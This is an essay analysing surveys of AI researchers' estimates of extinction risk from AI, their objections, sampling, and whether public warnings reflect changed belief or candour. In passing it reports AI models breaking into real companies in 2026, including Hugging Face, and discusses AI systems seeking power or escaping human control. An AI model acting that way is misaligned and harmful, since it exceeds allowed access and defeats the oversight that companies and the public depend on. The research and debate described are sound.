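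Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts also asked 671 people to what extent the public's concerns about future risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven per cent answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". A person can consistently think that most public fear is misinformed and that there is a 5% chance of disaster, but a reporter could quote that person on either side.

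### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter while he was president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

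He has a point about the long-run question. Respondents were told to assume that the machines would exist, so an answer can be higher than the respondent's overall estimate of the risk. But the three extinction questions contain no such assumption, and their medians were at least as high, so the assumption does not explain the 5%.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that AI Impacts asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Other answers in the survey partly support his complaint. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only one trait, that they would "take actions to attain power", had a median below even odds. Bostrom argues that a machine with the wrong goal is so dangerous because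 it would seek power. The typical respondent was thus fairly doubtful about the best-known route to extinction but still put the chance of extinction at 5% or 10%. Some may have been thinking of other routes, such as misuse, and others of no particular route.

However, the version of the question that named a cause, losing control, had the highest median of the three. This counts against the idea that the 5% would shrink once people had to think about something specific, although the question didn't include the detailed scenario van Erven wanted.

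O'Donovan and colleagues, the UCL team, object to asking for probabilities at all. They write that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that its approach reveals little about how unsure researchers are or how much they differ. They also say it left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This last criticism is mostly wrong, because AI Impacts also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The top-ranked scenarios were about harms other than extinction. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control (73%) and worsening inequality (71%).

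Respondents also disagreed widely. A single median hides this, but Grace and colleagues chart hundreds of individual responses, which range from near-certain flourishing to near-certain disaster. The UCL criticism applies more to the headlines than to the paper.

Grace defended the survey by arguing that somebody should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern. She told Scientific American that the question deserved "at least one survey" and that studying it need not exclude other research. She has also pointed out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. The order of questions could therefore have pushed only the other half towards thinking about doom.

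### Objections to the sample

Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, also got an invitation and ignored it, as she usually does when strangers email her asking for work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply because they get less email. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the two main conferences on AI and ethics.

Her point about junior people matters less than it might, because senior and junior respondents gave similar answers. Of the 2,704 people who answered the long-run question, 58%, or about 1,570, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. To bring the median below 5%, AI Impacts would have had to add more than 430 respondents from the missing conferences, all giving figures below 5%. At the survey's response rate, that would have taken nearly 3,000 invitations.

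Nonresponse is a bigger problem, because roughly six invited people did not reply for every one who did. Among respondents, 58% put the risk at 5% or more. If the share among the others were only ten percentage points lower, at 48%, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. The exact median is therefore less certain than readers might assume from the survey's size.

In its FAQ, AI Impacts gives several reasons, besides its vague invitation, to think the difference is small. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and extinction first came up on the third. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Bostrom's institute and MIRI, and response rates stayed between 8% and 9% before reminders, so it is unlikely that many people took part because they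 recognised a group known for worrying about AI.

Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would have raised the overall estimate.

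Grace's best evidence is still the 5% median among respondents who had barely considered the subject. Some of them chose an answer that AI Impacts illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this". Such people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to spread alarm about AI. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

This addresses the suspicion that the sample was full of people already very worried about AI risk, but not the problem of people who declined to take part because they disliked the project. Dietterich was one of them, and there must have been others. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were not taking part. Only twelve of the tens of thousands it had contacted did so, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention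 away from other problems. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate how common such objections were.

Even if everyone who didn't reply would have put the risk below 5%, about 9% of all the people AI Impacts wrote to would have put it at 5% or more. Worried researchers would then be a small minority, but the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously would still be false.

### Money from effective altruists

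Some researchers also told Scientific American that funding links might have shaped the survey's questions. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

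Grace answered that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone. She added that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 to reduce bias by paying respondents and then introduce bias to please funders. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that AI Impacts bent its results. It does not address the milder charge that funders who care about extinction are more likely to pay for surveys about extinction than for surveys about other topics, such as discrimination. That can influence which opinions the public hears about even when everyone involved is honest.

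### Whether a guess of 5% means anything

Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and they almost certainly had not. Their answers to other questions shifted by decades with the wording, which would not happen if they had firm views about the future. AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach even odds of high-level machine intelligence, and their answers came to 17 years. It asked others how likely such machines were within fixed periods, such as 20 years, and their answers implied even odds in 34 years. When it asked about automating every job instead of every task, the date for even odds moved from 2047 to 2116.

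People find small probabilities particularly hard to estimate. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, members of the public estimated existential risk from AI. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers reacted as strongly, an estimate of 5% would become roughly one in 20 million.

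Grace doubts that they would. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers stood for tiny risks too, or if only the people who wrote 5% were confused. She adds that anyone who thinks about AI for long will come across examples of unlikely events, yet the respondents who had thought about it most did not give lower figures.

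These are good arguments that respondents did not give 5% by mistake, but they are weaker evidence that respondents would have had any number in mind if nobody had asked for one. Much lower answers also came from "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other subjects. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, also led by Karger, their median probability of human extinction due to AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts who took part. Both figures should be lower than ESPAI's because the tournament asked only about extinction in this century. But both groups answered the same question, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of the AI experts'.

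Grace and colleagues concede most of this. They write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", and note that their respondents know about AI, not forecasting. In the FAQ, Grace defends the survey on narrower grounds. She says people had often assumed that nobody in AI was worried, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax, and that the answers show this assumption was false. She also argues that governments must guess about AI's future when deciding whether to regulate it, so they may as well know what the people closest to the technology would guess.

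Dietterich would rather see money go to careful studies of each risk and benefit. He and Grace don't really disagree here, because such studies would provide evidence about the danger itself, while ESPAI measures only what researchers think of it. Someone who wants to know whether LeCun's or Hinton's view is more typical of the field needs the survey, even if every respondent was guessing.

### The 2024 round

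AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but was still describing the results as coming soon on 31 October 2025. The results have since appeared as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes the respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". As before, respondents had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since 2,778 people had answered its own survey the year before.

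The delay matters when people quote the results as current opinion, because the answers were already at least ten months old when the results came out. Respondents answered well before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face or Anthropic's staff started posting about extinction.

### What University College London asked

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL, social scientists who study science and technology, wanted to know whether public debate and company priorities reflected what ordinary AI researchers thought. They identified 165,226 people who had written AI papers since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516 between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They sent two reminders and did not pay participants.

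| Stage | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote down their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

AI Impacts' response rate was two to three times UCL's. The rates were 15% and 7.6% if everyone who entered any answer is counted, and about 14% and 5.3% if only people who reached the end are counted. AI Impacts compares its 15% with a rate of 4% for UCL, which makes the gap look nearly fourfold. It also criticised UCL for dropping a fifth of the completed surveys. The reason seems ordinary, since O'Donovan and colleagues kept only the answers of people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form.

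Because the UCL survey drew so few replies, its results are at least as exposed to non-response bias as ESPAI's. They may be more exposed, because the team did not pay people to take part or report any check on who had not replied. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical.

About 87% of their respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were about equal, and 9% thought that the risks were greater. Among the British public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes people who saw an even balance, so the share who thought the benefits were greater is smaller.

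The 3% comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into categories. The team discussed and refined these, then assigned every answer up to three of 51 categories. The table gives the four most common worries, followed by hype and the categories closest to catastrophic risk.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
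| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The team therefore coded about 126 people's answers as existential risk and about 149 people's as alignment and control. Malicious use, the most common worry, accounted for barely a tenth of the answers, so 3.4% is about a third of the highest share and not a sign of unusual neglect.

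The categories also split a single worry across several labels. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable. The team counted that as disempowerment, not as existential risk, although AI Impacts had asked about that kind of outcome. Another wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". The team counted that answer under safety. Together, the last five categories in the table cover at most 12% of respondents, and fewer if any answer fell into more than one of them.

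Those five categories account for at most twelve per cent, and some of the worries in them are mild. The team's example of a worry about alignment is that people will use AI for important decisions without knowing whether it shares their interests, which could describe a bad system for approving loans. Conversely, if a researcher most feared that terrorists would design a virus with AI, the team probably coded the answer as malicious use. The coding shows clearly that most researchers worry first about what people will do with AI, but it is a less precise measure of how many fear a catastrophe.

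O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining the term. Of their respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. But Tech Brew (2025) reported that respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also more in favour of fast development and more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks. As in ESPAI, taking very powerful AI seriously seems to go with both higher hopes and more fear of disaster.

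### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

The UCL figure is the share of researchers who named existential risk, while AI Impacts' figure is the median probability that researchers gave for extinction. Of 100 researchers, 97 might put the risk of extinction at 5% but worry more about something else, while the other three worry about little besides extinction. AI Impacts would then record a median of 5%, and UCL would find that 3% named existential risk.

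If the ninety-seven put the risk at zero, the median in AI Impacts' ESPAI survey would fall to 0%, but UCL would still find 3%. Readers can't infer from the UCL result how likely researchers think extinction is, or from the ESPAI result how much time they spend worrying about it.

The people who answered ESPAI in 2023 held both attitudes. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%, but when AI Impacts asked how concerned they were about various risks, they put misinformation well ahead of everything except the manipulation of opinion. UCL's respondents, who were free to write anything, put misinformation third. The two surveys agree fairly well on what researchers worry about from day to day.

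O'Donovan and colleagues offer the 3% figure as a corrective to the emphasis on "long-term, speculative risks" in AI safety. It is reasonable evidence about priorities, and it suggests that the researchers who speak about extinction in public are untypical in putting it first. It is not evidence that the other 97% consider the risk negligible. Readers of the January 2024 newspaper headlines made the opposite mistake if they concluded that the typical AI researcher was preoccupied with the end of humanity.

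A respondent can likewise assign extinction a 5% probability and still think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Whether that is sensible depends on how much weight one gives to an irreversible outcome, and neither team asked respondents about that.

### Other surveys in 2025 and 2026

Other teams did not ask for probabilities of doom. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 475 members of the AAAI, 76% of whom thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Given a choice, 77% preferred to aim for AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. Neither result is much evidence of how likely the respondents thought a catastrophe was. A researcher who doubts, as LeCun does, that bigger language models will produce AGI may still expect someone to find another way within twenty years.

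The Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 people it called AI experts with those of the American public. The experts were more optimistic about the technology, but both groups wanted more regulation.

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, close to UCL's. They used a statistical method to group respondents by the pattern of their answers about risks and benefits, and did the same with a survey of the public.

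| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Bao and colleagues found that the largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, and that this group was twice as large as the one that was simply positive. This matches the ESPAI respondents who gave some probability to both extremes, although the two surveys used different questions and samples. Describing AI researchers as either optimists or pessimists would therefore be wrong for many of them.

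Safety specialists remain much more worried than the field as a whole. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for existential risk. Their community had formed around that risk, so the figure reflects the beliefs of people who work on the problem rather than those of AI researchers in general. It is close to the 20% and 30% that safety specialists gave Bensinger in 2021. Readers disputed how well the group represented even the safety community, because some of that community's camps, such as the one around MIRI, belong to different social circles. MIRI's staff gave by far the highest estimates in 2021, so including more of them would probably have raised the median.

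### Slower or faster

Most of these questions were about what researchers expected. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, which removed the objection that a slower company or country would fall behind.

| Preferred pace | Share |
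|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more respondents wanted AI to go faster (39%) than wanted it to slow down (35%), and 70% thought society should give research on reducing AI's risks higher priority. Many must therefore have wanted more safety research without wanting AI to slow down, which may help explain why the pause letter that spring divided people who agreed about the danger.

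Opinion may have shifted by November 2026. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A rise from 35% would be large, and it would be consistent with the events of that summer, when AI models broke into real companies and more than a thousand people at frontier companies asked for the means to slow down.

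But the two results are not directly comparable. A researcher can feel more hopeful about a slower pace without wanting anyone to impose one. "Slowing or stopping" also covers both people who would like companies to take a few extra months over each release and people who want a permanent ban. Any estimate of how much opinion has moved depends on who answered each survey and what they took "slowing" to mean.

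Sandle presents the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, but it had already done so by 2023. More than a third of ESPAI's respondents that autumn preferred slower progress, while only about a tenth had ever taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

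## How far anonymous answers differ from public positions

Evan Hubinger made headlines when he wrote under his own name that there was a better than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. CBS News' headline was *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His figure would have looked much less remarkable as an anonymous survey answer. According to AI Impacts, between a third and a half of ESPAI's respondents in 2023 gave a 10% or higher chance of extinction or something similar, though with no ten-year limit. About 1,000 people gave such an answer to the long-run question alone, and few of them can have said so to a reporter.

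### Why nobody has matched the two

No study has tested whether researchers say in public what they think in private by collecting both answers from the same people. ESPAI's organisers promised anonymity, and most respondents have no public position to compare with their survey answer. Where a public position exists, it usually takes a different form from a survey answer. A signature on a letter contains no probability. A spoken figure is often a minimum, like the "at least 10%" that Neel Nanda gave in the video The Jerusalem Post covered, which someone with a private estimate of 40% could also truthfully say.

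Surveyors could ask respondents for permission to link their answers to their names, but researchers whose private estimates differ from their public ones would refuse or repeat the cautious figure they give in public. Randomly assigning researchers to answer anonymously or by name would work better. If surveyors asked 500 researchers for anonymous estimates and another 500 for estimates to publish with their names, and the medians were 10% and 4%, the difference would measure how much publicity lowers the group's answers without revealing anyone's private view. The researchers most nervous about publicity would probably drop out of the named group, so surveyors would also have to count refusals. None of the surveys described so far used this design.

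The remaining methods are indirect. One can compare public statements with survey answers from similar researchers, follow one person's remarks over time, count how many people sign a letter anonymously when it allows that, or ask researchers to guess what their colleagues think.

Hubinger and Nanda both work on safety, and safety specialists' median estimates in the 2021 and February 2026 surveys were between 20% and 30%. The estimates the two gave in public, which newspapers reported with alarm, were if anything lower. Part of the difference must come from the ten-year limit on Hubinger's estimate and from the surveys' broader definitions of disaster. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that they exaggerated their worry for an audience.

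### Three ways for warnings to multiply

Public warnings could become more common because researchers came to believe the risk was higher, because they became more willing to say what they already believed, or because the public began hearing from different people. A rise in the number of warnings does not by itself show which of these happened.

| What changed | Worried researchers | Worried researchers who speak | Warnings the public hears |
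|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100, then 400 | 10, then 40 | 10, then 40 |
| Candour | 400 throughout | 10, then 40 | 10, then 40 |
| Who is heard | 400 throughout | 40 throughout | 10, then 40 |

If public warnings increased because researchers' beliefs changed, anonymous estimates of risk should rise along with the warnings. Anonymous estimates should stay level if researchers became more candid, or if different researchers began to be heard. An anonymous survey can therefore detect a change in belief, but distinguishing the other two explanations requires the histories of particular people. If candour changed, the people who start to speak should have held their views for some time. If the change was in who is heard, the speakers should be saying much what they had always said, to a larger audience.

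### The survey series

ESPAI's median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell in the October 2023 survey, after Hinton and Bengio had spoken out that spring. A field-wide rise in the estimated risk is therefore a poor explanation for the public warnings that year.

According to AI Impacts, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022. Over the next fourteen months, it moved thirteen years closer, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for automating every job moved by 48 years.

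The long-run risk question has no deadline, so a respondent could come to think the danger is much closer and still give the same answer. For example, a respondent might be sure that such machines will arrive eventually and put the risk at 5% if they do. With even odds of arrival by 2047, half of that risk, 2.5%, comes from machines built by then. A year earlier, when the even-odds date was 2060, the same 2.5% was spread over the years to 2060. Hinton and Bengio described roughly this change in their own views.

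The belief explanation remains plausible in a narrower form, and the timing fits it well, since respondents' forecast dates held steady in years with few public warnings and shifted suddenly in the year with many. The order of events is less clear, because the famous warnings came out between March and May, and respondents answered in October, when they had had months to read them. Some may have brought their dates forward because Hinton had, or ChatGPT may have changed everyone's forecasts at once.

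Other answers changed too early for a change in belief to explain the rise in public warnings. The share who thought society should give safety research "much more" priority more than doubled between 2016 and 2022, to about a third, and was still about a third in 2023. By this measure, private concern grew in years when few researchers voiced it in public, then held steady in the year when the warnings multiplied. One would expect this pattern if researchers had become more candid or if the choice of speakers had changed. The share who thought Russell's problem was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI did rise after 2022, by ten percentage points to 70%, but it had risen by more than twice as much before ChatGPT.

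A bigger limitation is that these surveys mostly cover people outside the frontier companies, while the warnings of 2026 came from inside. The median for conference authors could stay at 5% even if a few thousand company staff changed their minds completely. Some did report a change. Paul Christiano, in the statement Chivers covered, attributed his view of the near-term risk to recent progress. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher with a decade in the field, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again", even though she constantly updated her predictions. Both remarks are again about timing and speed.

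In the November 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Journalists' choice of whom to quote cannot directly raise that share, so if it really has grown since 2023, some researchers have changed their minds about something. They may think disaster is more likely or closer, they may have lost trust in the companies after the summer's break-ins, or they may find a slowdown more realistic now that chief executives talk about one. The result is consistent with any of these explanations, so it is not evidence that the median estimate of the risk has moved from 5%. Testing that would require asking researchers ESPAI's extinction questions again, with the same wording, after the events of 2026.

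### Candour or a change of speakers

The best evidence for candour comes from what six people signed and then posted over six weeks in 2026. A copy of the signatory list of *Pacing the Frontier*, made on 28 July, the day of its release, includes Jacob Coxon, Hubinger, Samuel Marks, Drake Thomas, Jason Wolfe and Julie Steele. In September all six posted far blunter things than the statement they had signed. It seems likelier that most of them already held these views in July, and that Coxon's post made it easier to say so, than that all six revised their estimates over the summer. Hubinger, for one, presented his belief as one he already held.

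This evidence is still weaker than it looks, because a text that a thousand people must agree to sign will be milder than what many of them think. Those who signed in July may have had no occasion to write anything stronger, so their signatures don't show that they were holding back.

The public record for 2023 also depends on when researchers had a chance to state their views. A researcher who had worried about extinction since 2014, and had always been willing to say so, had little chance to be counted until the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement to sign that year. Signing it would have looked like a change of mind.

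The argument that public positions shifted because different researchers were heard depends on how widely researchers disagree in surveys. In 2022 a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, and nearly half put it at 10% or more. A reporter could write an article quoting only researchers from one of these groups, and every quote could be accurate. Until 2023 many articles drew on LeCun, Ng and Etzioni, and a reader would have underestimated how worried researchers were. One commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results wrote that LeCun seemed to be "a bit of an outlier" in his field.

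O'Donovan and colleagues think the public now hears too much about extinction compared with researchers' other worries. According to Tech Brew, they wrote that researchers' varied opinions are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom run AI companies. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team adds that existential risk was not among the top ten worries in its survey, and that the researcher who did most of the coding was struck by how immediate and varied the worries were. Both complaints can be right because they concern different periods. The public seems to have heard too little worry about extinction before 2023 and may hear a disproportionate amount now, though the anonymous answers changed far less than the coverage did.

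People with mixed views have been the least heard in both periods. Even among 2023 ESPAI respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely than good ones, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

On this evidence, the warnings of 2023 had more to do with researchers expecting advanced AI sooner and having new occasions to speak than with their thinking the risk was higher. In 2026, researchers seem more likely to have been speaking more openly than to have changed their minds, but nobody has surveyed company staff in a way that would rule out a change of belief.

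### Who hid their names on Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* let employees sign anonymously, and the share who did so is a rough measure of caution. On the copied list, 867 people signed by name and 267 (24% of the total) signed anonymously. The organisers printed each anonymous signer's employer, so readers can count anonymous signers by employer.

| Employer | By name | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
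|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 405 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 272 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 124 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 51 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 15 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 867 | 267 | 24% |

Google's signers were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to withhold their names, and with this many signers the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Meta's figure is much less reliable, because its share would have equalled Anthropic's if four more of its 62 signers had withheld their names.

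Leaders' support does not seem to fully explain why some employees signed openly and others anonymously. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is not among the names on the copied list. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, but its staff were still more likely to stay anonymous than OpenAI's. A quarter of Anthropic's signers hid their names even though they agreed with their chief executive, which suggests that many were not mainly afraid of the company. They may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online, questions from family, or trouble with a future employer.

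The larger problem is that the list contains only people who were willing to sign, whether by name or anonymously. Suppose 100 people at each of two companies agree with a statement. At the first, 80 sign by name and 20 anonymously. At the second, 16 sign by name, 4 sign anonymously, and 80 are too nervous to do either, perhaps because they don't trust the organisers to keep their names secret. The anonymous share of signatures is 20% at both companies. A low share can therefore mean either that staff feel safe or that only the bold took part.

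Four of the five current employees who signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024 did so anonymously, or 80%, compared with 24% of signers in the 2026 figure. This fall is also not good evidence of greater candour, because the 2024 signers were criticising their employers and most of the 2026 signers were not.

Signing by name in July also did not show what would happen to someone who went further. OpenAI fired three of the named signatories, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. Their signatures are unlikely to have had anything to do with the dismissals, because 269 of their colleagues, including senior executives, signed by name too.

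### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Worried researchers may not speak candidly, even when nobody threatens them, if they wrongly think they are alone. To check for this kind of misperception, known as pluralistic ignorance, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, then guessed what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The results cover 327 people who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all who had.

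One statement in the survey was that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Some who disagreed commented that the comparison to nuclear war was too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder version. Others objected to the idea that software makes decisions at all. The word "plausibly" is also open to interpretation. Twenty-three percent of respondents both agreed with the statement and expected their field's future effect on the world to be good.

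The respondents often badly misjudged one another's views. Their largest error was about scaling up. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues had faith in it, when only 17% did. They guessed that 53% wanted more use of insights from neighbouring sciences, when 82% did. They also underestimated by 19 percentage points how many colleagues thought most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, and Michael and colleagues suggest that these critics may have been keeping quiet in public. People suspect something similar about catastrophic risk, where speaking up is professionally awkward.

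There is little sign that respondents misjudged their colleagues' views on catastrophic risk. They correctly guessed that colleagues were split on whether artificial general intelligence should be a priority (58% agreed) and on whether recent progress was leading towards it (57%). Michael and colleagues name only two statements on which the field was noticeably more divided than its members thought, and both concern the technical ingredients of language systems. The statement about catastrophe, with which 36% agreed, would have been a third if respondents had thought that almost nobody took the danger seriously. This counts against Hendrycks's claim, a year later, that people in AI believed there were only "a handful of doomers", at least for this branch of the field.

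The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong, though. When asked whether governments should regulate language technology, 41% of respondents agreed, and the average guess was about right. Yet 31% had guessed that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would agree. A worried researcher who makes that kind of mistake has a reason to keep quiet, even if other people's overestimates cancel it out in the average. Respondents who were completely sure of their guesses had the largest average error.

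Michael and colleagues also warn that people may agree or disagree partly to signal which camp they belong to, and describe the answers as somewhere between belief and signalling. An anonymous answer therefore doesn't simply reveal what a researcher privately believes. For example, a researcher who is tired of hearing about extinction can tick "disagree" to express annoyance, even though no colleague or employer will see the answer.

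## Professional identity as an explanation

Some of the more worried AI researchers think that colleagues who find talk of extinction tiresome played down catastrophic risk because it threatened both the standing of a field they had worked hard to make respectable and their sense of having done something useful with their lives.

Anonymous surveys could help distinguish these two motives. A researcher who believes the danger is real but plays it down to protect the field should sound more worried in an anonymous survey than in an interview. One who can't bear to think that their life's work was harmful may avoid that conclusion even in private, in which case anonymity would not change their answer. ESPAI's median of 5% suggests that most respondents had not avoided the thought. The quarter who answered 0% in 2022 may have avoided it, or may have disagreed that the danger was real.

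### What researchers had to protect

AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) blames this partly on vague theory and partly on opportunism. Funders lost patience more than once. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had not delivered what it promised, and British support shrank. American military funders also cut back in the 1970s. In the late 1980s the market collapsed for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and research money became scarce again. Researchers call these periods "AI winters".

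According to the essay *Facing AI extinction* (2023), by 2012, after several rounds of failed hype, most researchers who stayed in the field had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and worked on particular tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, the essay argues, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction.

Both the warning that machines may overpower people and the failed promises depend on the assumption that machines may become very capable. Someone who had learned to distrust the promises would distrust the warning too, as much because of a reasonable lesson from experience as in defence. Fear of another collapse also fits the dates poorly. AI was attracting heavy investment when the best-known dismissals appeared, and respondents to the 2016 survey averaged under nine years in the field, so most had probably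 started long after the last winter. They may still have picked up the attitude from their supervisors.

The association with films made the subject more awkward. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of possible research directions, notes that the idea of existential risk from AI first became popular as science fiction, and that sensational press coverage was "a deterrent for some academics". The survey found no technical research agenda that discussed the risk explicitly and at length. It attributes this silence partly to computer scientists having no habit of writing about the harm their technologies might do. Researchers who never mentioned extinction in their papers may therefore have left out other harms too, such as loss of privacy.

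Fear of regulation is harder to document. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced how warnings from prestigious people with questionable knowledge of AI influenced policy documents in Europe and the United States between 2014 and 2018, while AI experts were largely absent from the debate. That gave researchers a motive to push back, but they also had good reason to object to officials taking advice about AI from, say, a physicist, whether or not they felt threatened.

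### Statements that draw a line

Gieryn's idea of boundary-work, scientists' efforts to mark off respectable science from its rivals, best fits those early dismissals that describe the worried people instead of their argument. In October 2019, Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* quoted Etzioni comparing the fear of killer robots to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. Etzioni blamed such fear on "not knowing what impact the new technology will have", which implied that AI researchers understood the technology and that Musk and Hawking did not. Russell replied that Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders, had also raised concerns. In 2016 Russell and Dafoe had already accused Etzioni of attacking Bostrom personally under the pretext of disputing a survey.

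The Stanford panel's 2016 report is a more mixed case. The panel wrote that, unlike in the movies, no "race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell found no argument for the claim that such robots were probably impossible, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" against a perceived attack on AI.

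The reference to movies does look like boundary-work. So does a later account of the project. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts the specialised technologies in the report with the general intelligence "often mentioned in the media". But it describes general intelligence as much further off, not as impossible. The panel's sentence about a race of robots is also narrower than the claim Russell took from it, that human-level AI cannot exist. Other researchers were sceptical too. In Etzioni's anonymous 2016 poll, a quarter of the AAAI Fellows who replied said superintelligence would never arrive. An anonymous answer does little for a field's image, so at least some eminent researchers seem to have sincerely believed this.

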